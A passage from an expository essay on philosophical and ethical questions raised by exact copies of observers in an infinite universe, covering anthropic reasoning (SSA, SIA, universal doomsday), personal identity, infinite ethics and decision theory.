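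That last assumption does much of the work. In the infinite limit every single list of results has a squared amplitude of zero, as Moulay (2015), in *Time-dependent cosmological interpretation of quantum mechanics*, also calculates, so you can't discard a list for that reason alone. Aguirre and Tegmark instead group the lists by the frequencies in them. The group that agrees with Born's rule has a total of one, and the rest have a total of zero. But ignoring a group because its total is zero is itself a small piece of Born's rule. They have reduced the rule to a weaker assumption, which is worth something, but they haven't derived it from copies alone. (They reply that classical statistical mechanics also has to ignore exceptions of this kind.)

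They also raise a circularity problem. Eternal inflation relies on quantum events to produce the infinite space, and those events must have probabilities before there are any copies to count. One of their suggestions is to keep Born's rule as an axiom for that stage.

### How evidence can favour one theory

Copies also create a problem for ordinary evidence. The microwave background has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, compares the theory that gives this value with a rival that puts it at 3.1 kelvin. In a large enough universe, some observers will measure 2.7 kelvin even if the rival is true, because their brains formed by a rare random fluctuation or because they live in an unusually cool region. Both theories therefore predict, with a probability of practically one, that somebody makes exactly our observations. If our evidence were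 only that somebody makes them, no measurement could help us decide between the theories.

Bostrom answers that we know something more specific, namely that *we* measured 2.7 kelvin. To use this fact, he proposes the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your reference class. Nearly everyone who measures the temperature properly gets 2.7 kelvin if that is the true value, but only a minute fraction do if the true value is 3.1 kelvin, so our measurement strongly favours 2.7.

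Cosmologists already reason like this. Tegmark's example is the claim that observations rule out a strongly curved open universe at 99.9% confidence. This means that if space were infinite and curved in that way, fewer than one Hubble volume in a thousand would show spots in the microwave background as large as those we see.

Bostrom sets infinity aside by assuming a finite number of observers. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) bases probabilities on the fraction of observers who have a given property. In an infinite universe, calculating that fraction requires a measure, which is a rule for weighting infinitely many observers. For a single uniform space, one such rule is to calculate the fraction inside a sphere and take its limit as the sphere grows.

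The self-indication assumption (SIA), which treats your existence as evidence for theories with more observers, runs into problems sooner. Barlow (2024), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, compares it with SSA using the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and remembers no earlier waking. When the sleeper wakes, SSA-style reasoning gives heads a probability of 1/2, and SIA-style reasoning gives it 1/3.

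SIA multiplies a theory's odds by the number of observers it predicts. With infinitely many observers instead of two wakings, this means that any theory predicting infinitely many, however implausible at the start, beats every finite one. Barlow notes that this kind of reasoning leads to certainty that the universe is infinite before anyone has looked at the sky. Most people take such an easy proof of Tegmark's first premise as a reason to distrust SIA. SIA also gives no way to compare two infinite theories, because both predict infinitely many observers.

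Weighting each possible universe by its number of observers can fail even if every possible universe is finite. *Anthropics in infinite universes* points out that an infinite *expected* number of observers is enough to cause the problem. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of two observers, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight and so on. Each possibility adds one to the expected number, so the total is infinite and the weights can't be turned into probabilities. One repair is to compare observers per unit of volume, but that again requires a measure.

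Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, distrust any assumption that we are typical, and hold that a fundamental theory can predict what we might see without one. On their approach, the evidence is only that at least one observer has our data. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, object that this would end experimental science. Suppose one theory gives a certain result a 90% chance and another gives it 10%. If there is only one laboratory, the result favours the first theory by nine to one. With two laboratories, the chances that at least one sees the result are 99% and 19%, so the ratio falls to about five to one. With a hundred, it is almost one to one, so building more laboratories would make experiments less informative.

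Srednicki and Hartle's 2009 paper partly answers the objection. They add a "xerographic distribution", which gives the probability that you are any particular copy, and test it together with the physical theory. In their toy universe, each cycle of time is either red or blue, and you see red. Suppose all 100 cycles are red under one theory and only 10 are red under the other. If you assume you are typical of all observers, your observation favours the all-red theory by ten to one. If you assume you are typical only of observers who see red, it favours neither. They extend the calculation to infinite space by using the fractions of red and blue regions, provided those fractions are well defined.

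Treating typicality as one more hypothesis is reasonable, but it makes it easy for a theorist to save a failing theory by declaring us unusual. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, argue instead for a fixed rule that you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who shares your present beliefs about yourself and your surroundings. They argue that if the theory in question is true, this rule maximizes the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly. They don't solve the measure problem, but they expect their rule to apply to infinite universes once someone does.

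### Universal doomsday

The choice between SSA and SIA affects how long you should expect humanity to last. The traditional doomsday argument starts from your birth rank, your place in the order of human births, which is roughly the hundred-billionth. That rank would be ordinary if 200 billion people ever live, but surprisingly early if 200 trillion do. So your rank seems to be evidence that humanity will end soon.

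Knobe and colleagues argue that this changes if the universe contains infinitely many civilizations like ours. Suppose that 90% of civilizations are short-lived and that each long-lived one holds 1,000 times as many people. Before you use your birth rank, you could be anyone, and nearly everyone lives in a long-lived civilization. Your chance of being in a short-lived one is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

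Each civilization has exactly one person with your birth rank, whether it lasts or not. Out of every 1,000 people with that rank, 900 live in short-lived civilizations, so taking your rank into account raises your chance of living in one to 90%, which is the proportion of civilizations that are short-lived. Your early rank has only undone your initial bias towards crowded civilizations, and it gives you no special reason to fear for your own.

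But the 90% is a guess, and your birth rank is relevant to it. We can compare two theories about civilizations in general, using the population of a short-lived civilization as the unit.

| Per 1,000 civilizations | Most are short-lived | Most are long-lived |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | 900 | 100 |
| Long-lived | 100 | 900 |
| Total population | 100,900 | 900,100 |
| People with your birth rank | 1,000 | 1,000 |

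A random person is about 8.9 times as likely to have your rank if most civilizations are short-lived. If you started with equal confidence in the two theories, SSA implies odds of about 8.9 to 1 in favour of short-lived civilizations. Knobe and colleagues call this "universal doomsday" because it concerns how long civilizations last everywhere.

They conclude from this difference that your birth rank gives you no extra reason to worry that one particular asteroid is heading for Earth, since its orbit has nothing to do with other solar systems. But they think it does give you some reason to worry that planetary systems like ours generally contain more dangerous asteroids than astronomers have found.

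The self-indication assumption (SIA) would cancel this effect completely. The optimistic theory has 8.9 times as many people in the same number of civilizations, so SIA favours it by exactly the factor that your birth rank counts against it. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* uses this to argue for SIA, claiming that every rival view has to accept the doomsday argument. Knobe and colleagues leave SIA out because it is controversial.

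A narrower reference class also blocks the argument. If you compare yourself only with people who know that they have your birth rank, both theories make your rank certain, so it can't favour either theory. The choice of reference class seems to me the weakest point in universal doomsday, since the physics doesn't determine how wide the class should be.

### Tegmark turns against infinity

In 2003 Tegmark treated the measure problem as unfinished work. In *Infinity* (Tegmark, 2014), an essay answering the website Edge's question about which scientific ideas were ready for retirement, he calls it "the greatest crisis facing modern physics". He argues that inflation predicts infinitely many copies of you who between them get every physically possible result, so any attempt to calculate a probability ends in infinity divided by infinity. He concludes that one of the assumptions behind the calculation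 must be wrong, and he most suspects the assumption that infinity exists in nature.

Tegmark's proposal concerns very small distances as well as very large ones, because inflation can make an infinite space only if space is continuous and can stretch without limit. A rubber band looks continuous too, but it is made of atoms and snaps if you pull it too far. If space is similar, inflation can't produce an infinite volume, and the measure problem doesn't arise.

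Tegmark argues that physics can do without infinity, noting that the observable universe contains only about 10^89 objects, most of them photons, and that physicists have never measured anything to more than about 17 decimal places. Computer simulations of galaxies and weather also use only finite numbers. None of this shows that space is finite, because we would see a finite number of objects even if space were infinite, and a finite simulation can approximate something infinite. The measure problem, which is the difficulty of calculating probabilities in an infinite space, is a better reason to doubt that such a space exists, but it doesn't rule one out. Tegmark himself earlier described the problem as treatable within a single uniform space, and the doppelgänger claim requires only such a space.

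If Tegmark's suspicion is right, though, the main argument for the doppelgänger fails, because nobody has a reason to expect that a finite space would be large enough to contain a copy of you.

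## What copies mean for identity and for ethics

If Tegmark's later doubts about infinity are mistaken and the copies exist, whether one of them is you depends on what "the same person" means. Two newspapers from one print run are qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, but you can burn one and still read the other. You and the child in your old school photograph look different but are numerically identical, meaning you are one person. Tegmark's calculation concerns only qualitative identity.

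### Whether your copy is you

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* puts most theories of survival into two groups. On brute-physical views, a future person is you if that person has your body or is the same living organism as you. Your copy has a different body, which grew from a different embryo, so on these views it is somebody else.

On psychological-continuity views, a future person is you if they inherit your memories, beliefs and other mental features. Your copy has all of these but didn't inherit them from you. The usual versions require later mental states to exist largely because of earlier ones, but your copy remembers a tenth birthday because of a party on the copy's own planet. The encyclopedia's imaginary duplicating machine, which scans you in one box and builds your double in another, creates a closer tie because the double's memories come from yours.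 In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) also doubts that a duplicate with no special causal connection to you would be you.

A few philosophers drop the causal requirement. In 2005, Scott Campbell defended one such view, psychological sequentialism, which requires only that the later mental states be similar enough to the earlier ones and follow soon enough. Yi (2014), in *Against psychological sequentialism*, argues that the view has implausible consequences. In Yi's example, a body dematerializes in an instant, and stray molecules then happen to form an identical one. A sequentialist has to accept that this preserves everything that matters in survival. Brueckner and Buford (2013) also criticize the view in *Against Psychological Sequentialism*.

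If sequentialism were true, you might lose little by dying here, because somewhere a copy in exactly your last state goes on living. (Whether that copy follows "soon enough" depends on the choice of clock.) But infinitely many copies would go on from that state, and you can't be numerically identical to several different people. Philosophers raise the same problem with a thought experiment in which surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a different head, and both recipients wake up with your memories. The most common solution is that you survive only if exactly one person continues your mental life. Without a causal requirement, that rule would mean that nobody in an infinite universe survives from one second to the next.

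The sequentialist can avoid this problem by agreeing with the philosopher Derek Parfit that identity isn't what matters, and that it is enough for someone to continue your mental life. This is not very comforting, because infinitely many of the copies who share your last moment recover, but infinitely many others live on in pain.

Zuboff, in *One Self*, has a more radical reason for thinking that you would survive. He imagines your brain and an exact duplicate at opposite ends of an operating table, with a scientist feeding both the same signals. The scientist swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the other, and you presumably stay where you are. The same is true as the scientist swaps the remaining quarters one by one. But the result looks the same as if the scientist had exchanged the two brains whole, in which case you would have moved. Zuboff doubts that where you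 are could depend only on how the swap was done, and concludes that one subject was having one experience in both places all along. On this view, if you die here, you survive as long as a duplicate does elsewhere, just as a novel survives as long as any copy of it does.

An ordinary object's history does settle such questions, though. If two neighbours with identical cars exchange parts one at a time over several years, each still has the same car at the end, whereas if they swap cars overnight, each has the other's. Nobody concludes that there was only ever one car. Zuboff thinks that subjects are different because, unlike brains, they can't be half replaced, but that supports saying that you stay where you are, not that you were in both places.

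Zuboff goes further, arguing that all conscious beings are one person because every experience has the same quality of being "mine". His main evidence is statistical. Finding a thousand coins all heads up is 2^1000 times more likely if they are double-headed than if they are fair. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm cell out of 200 million fertilised the egg at your conception, and because each of your ancestors had the same luck. If any conscious being would have been you, your existence didn't depend on that luck, so Zuboff takes the fact that you exist as evidence for his view.

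Zuboff's argument, like the self-indication assumption, treats your own existence as evidence for a theory. Zuboff argues that the combination that led to your conception would have been special for you even if it had never come about, but before your conception there was nobody for whom it could be special. If Zuboff is right, your distant copy is you only in the sense that the person next door is also you.

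### One experience or two

Even if your copy is a different person, the two of you might share a single experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, separates this question from that of personal identity, since one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two people might share one. He uses "Unification" for the view that two brains in the same state have one experience between them, and "Duplication" for the view that they have two.

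Bostrom argues for Duplication partly on ethical grounds. If someone makes an exact copy of a brain in severe pain, Unification implies that there is no more pain than before. In an infinite universe, where every possible state of a human brain occurs somewhere anyway, Unification implies that no torturer has ever added any pain to the world.

Unification would also undermine Bostrom's account of evidence, which relies on most observers measuring the true temperature of the microwave background. There is no such majority if each exact experience occurs only once, however many brains have it.

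Both arguments start from consequences we would dislike, but those consequences might be real. Bostrom also points out that Unification would have an odd consequence for your own brain. It might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that occurs nowhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a state that another brain has already been in. A defender of Unification could reply that all the matching brains support the one experience together, which removes some of the oddity but none of the ethical difficulty.

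Duplication restores less of our influence than it seems to. If it is true, a torturer can add a particular pain, but an infinite universe contains infinitely many pains with or without that one.

### What your choices change

Bostrom (2016), in *Infinite ethics*, explains that if the world contains infinite amounts of good and bad, and you can affect only finite amounts, ordinary arithmetic implies that you can't change its value. Philosophers have proposed other ways to compare infinite worlds, but Knutzen (2024), in *Every History*, argues that copies create a further difficulty even if one of those proposals works.

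Like Garriga and Vilenkin, Knutzen starts from the claim that every physically possible finite history occurs somewhere, and adds that nothing you do affects which histories occur. If both claims are true, your actions never change how good the universe is as a whole.

Knutzen's argument requires only histories that closely match ours up to some decision and then diverge, such as one in which Gavrilo Princip doesn't shoot the Archduke, not exact repetitions of ours. We have no reason to believe that anything prevents particles from forming worlds that differ from ours only after a human decision. If something did, the history most like ours could in principle be one in which the Cambrian explosion of animal life never happened. Knutzen excludes choices that a person could never bring themselves to make, which partly answers Satta's doubt that copies do everything imaginable.

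An example illustrates the claim that you are powerless. Suppose Ayumi needs help that you can easily give, copies of you elsewhere face the same choice with copies of her, and two-thirds of them help. Here "two-thirds" is again a limit inside a growing sphere. If a sphere contains N of these encounters, including yours, changing your decision changes the fraction by 1/N. Among three million encounters, your refusal would reduce the number of helpers from 2,000,000 to 1,999,999. As the sphere grows, 1/N shrinks to zero, so the limit is exactly two-thirds whatever you do. It would stay the same even if a million people changed their minds with you.

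Knutzen attributes the ratio to the physical laws that determine how often each kind of event happens. Even if only, say, 95% of possible histories occurred, your decision still wouldn't change the overall pattern.

Knutzen draws three conclusions:

- Our lives are globally insignificant, because they make no difference to what the universe as a whole is like. They can still be meaningful, since worthwhile projects and relationships are local.
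- Moral principles that tell us to promote value have to mean "promote value around here", or they demand the impossible. "Here" can include everything we could ever affect. Most moral theories contain some duty to do good, so this applies well beyond consequentialism.
- Impersonal consequentialism faces a serious challenge. This is the view that we should judge acts by the value they produce, from what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "point of view of the universe".

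From that point of view, Knutzen argues, your choices only determine which of many similar histories you are in. Humanity dies out early in the 22nd century in some histories and late in the 567th in others. All of these histories happen, so an impersonal consequentialist seems to have no reason to care which one is ours. Theories based on respect for persons avoid this problem, because what you owe Ayumi doesn't depend on events in distant regions. Knutzen doesn't call the challenge decisive, and rejects the conclusion that nothing matters, because a mistake in the argument is more likely than our having no reason to help people.

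### Which concerns survive

Whether the copies matter to your choices depends largely on what you care about. Knobe and colleagues describe someone who wants to go jogging herself, so it makes no difference to her that infinitely many copies will go and infinitely many won't. A father who runs to comfort his crying daughter cares about her in particular, so the existence of infinitely many identical girls won't discourage him.

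Other concerns are harder to justify if the universe contains infinitely many copies. A donor to a bird charity can't increase the total number of goldfinches if there are already infinitely many. An art collector who values a painting as the only one of its kind is mistaken, although it may be the only one within 10^100 parsecs (a parsec is about three light-years), and that may be enough for the collector. Fear of human extinction still makes sense if you value the particular people and institutions on Earth, since distant civilizations are no consolation for losing them. But it is a mistake to fear that the universe would lose the only beings like us, because there are others elsewhere.

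Knobe and colleagues suggest that people who care about total happiness could instead aim to make some finite group happier without affecting anyone else. This is close to a Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Helping Ayumi is an improvement by this standard, even though total happiness is infinite either way. Another version of the principle compares places instead of people. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson similarly find that many ways of extending totals to infinite worlds let us reason as if only the part we can affect existed.

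Knutzen grants that a Pareto principle may correctly imply that you should help, but denies that this explains why an impersonal consequentialist should care. Whatever you do, some Ayumis get help and others don't, and from the point of view of the universe, your location has no special weight.

That answer is not very convincing. A consequentialist who accepts the Pareto principle only has to think that this Ayumi is the one you can affect, not that she matters more than the others. Your decision also doesn't move you from one existing history to another. If you had refused, you would still be here, and this Ayumi would be worse off.

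The Pareto principle also has a drawback, because it conflicts with the view that only the overall pattern matters. If we number the Ayumis 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can compare a universe where only the odd-numbered ones get help with one where number 2 gets help as well. Both have infinitely many Ayumis with help and infinitely many without, so renumbering them could turn one universe's list of who gets help into the other's. If only the overall pattern matters, the two universes are equally good. The Pareto principle ranks the second higher because number 2 is a particular person who is better off in it.

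So the dispute is again about numerical identity. Knutzen defines the moral quality of the world as its global pattern of value, and anyone who thinks it matters *who* gets help can reject that definition.

Schwitzgebel's work suggests a different objection, that perhaps no act meets the condition of making nobody worse off. When you raise your hand, some of the light it reflects escapes into space and slightly disturbs other matter, which disturbs more matter in turn. In an endless future, one of these disturbances eventually sets off a telescope's detector, and an astronomer wins a prize that she would otherwise have missed. By the same reasoning, nearly everything you do causes infinitely many good and bad events. Schwitzgebel concludes that we shouldn't judge actions by their total consequences over the life of the cosmos, and must discount or ignore the distant ones. His argument requires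 disturbances to keep spreading and new galaxies to keep forming forever, which is more speculative than infinite space, and Knutzen considers only finite histories.

### When your copies choose as you do

Your copies are in the same state as you, so they will probably make the same choice, and your decision is evidence about theirs. Suppose you think that either 90% or 10% of them will help Ayumi, and that the two are equally likely. If you help, the odds become nine to one in favour of 90%, so you should expect 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of them to help. If you refuse, you should expect 18% to help.

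Evidential decision theory recommends the act that you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. If you care how often Ayumis get help, the difference between 82% and 18% is a strong reason to help. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of your act matter. Your copies are too far away for your act to affect them, so on this theory the difference is irrelevant.

Knobe and colleagues raise the issue through the example of a novelist deciding whether to work or watch television. Working would maximize the expected frequency with which the novelist's copies also work. Knobe and colleagues assume that some form of causal decision theory is correct and set the point aside.

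Helping Ayumi is evidence that other copies help but doesn't cause them to, so the evidential argument doesn't give you the power that Knutzen denies you. The argument also works only if you are unsure how often they help. If you already know that exactly two-thirds of them do, you learn nothing about the frequency from your own decision, and the two theories agree.

### Whether repetition adds value

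A commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* suggests that even if two identical experiences count as two, they may not be worth twice as much as one. Schwitzgebel examines the same question for a universe that expands, collapses and then repeats its history exactly, with the value of one run set at 1.

| View of repetition | Two runs | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Values add up | 2 | Infinite |
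| Diminishing returns | Between 1 and 2 | Finite or infinite |
| Indifference | 1 | 1 |
| Repetition reduces value | Less than 1 | Lower still, perhaps infinitely bad |

A second *Mona Lisa* would presumably make the first less valuable, which seems to support the last row, but Schwitzgebel suspects this reflects how markets price scarce things. Indifference is also awkward for ethics. If exact repetition adds nothing, then helping Ayumi adds nothing, because identical acts of help happen elsewhere.

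Schwitzgebel's main argument against both views uses an imaginary goldfish with a thirty-second memory. It swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, enjoying exactly the same sights each time as if they were new. Stopping it would deprive it of something good, however many laps it has already swum. Schwitzgebel concludes that repetition has value, though perhaps with diminishing returns.

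The analogy is imperfect, because stopping the goldfish harms an animal that already exists, whereas a universe that never repeats deprives no existing being of another run. Endless repetition also might not add much value. If each run is worth half as much as the one before, infinitely many runs are together worth only twice as much as the first. Schwitzgebel assumes that the added value doesn't shrink towards zero.

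The case for welcoming an infinite cosmos also depends on the good in large regions outweighing the bad. Schwitzgebel asks what we should hope exists on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never contact. He expects most people would prefer a world with love, poetry and philosophy to a sterile rock, even if that world also had cruelty and disasters. If such worlds are good overall and repeating them adds value, an infinite cosmos is infinitely good. Someone who thinks that suffering usually outweighs everything else should hope for a small cosmos.

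### Creating people and caring for the living

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, starts from Tegmark's distance of 10^(10^29) metres, the figure in the technical chapter. He argues that if every possible person exists somewhere, deciding not to create someone here doesn't deprive that person of existence. He therefore cares less about creating many people and more about the welfare of people who are already alive. A smaller population with better lives would mean that more of the babies who exist somewhere anyway are born into good conditions.

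Suppose for every baby in an unhappy region there are 999 in happy ones. The happy regions could have ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life. That would raise the share of babies in happy regions from 99.9% to about 99.99%, but those babies would be only slightly happy. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a bad trade, but admits he is confused about how to reason about copies at all.

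A commenter called steven asked how anything we do could matter if all possible lives occur anyway. Yudkowsky's answer relies on proportions, since he wants as many of his future selves as possible to be happy. But the Ayumi example shows that one region can't change a proportion across infinite space. The argument about possible children also raises a problem for the living. If a possible child loses nothing by not being born here because the same child is born elsewhere, you could say that a sick neighbour loses nothing by going untreated because a copy gets treatment. To reject that conclusion, Yudkowsky has to care about this particular neighbour, which is a reason to help whatever the size of the universe.

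Carl Shulman objected that caring about proportions could lead us to neglect the people around us. A superintelligence could simulate people who live elsewhere and give them good lives. Raising the proportion of happy lives would take fewer simulations for a rare kind of person than for a common kind, and the people we meet are probably of common kinds.

Later in the discussion, Yudkowsky claimed more modestly that we can worry less about creating every kind of person because others will exist elsewhere. This claim doesn't require us to change any proportions, but it gives us no reason to prioritize people who are already alive.
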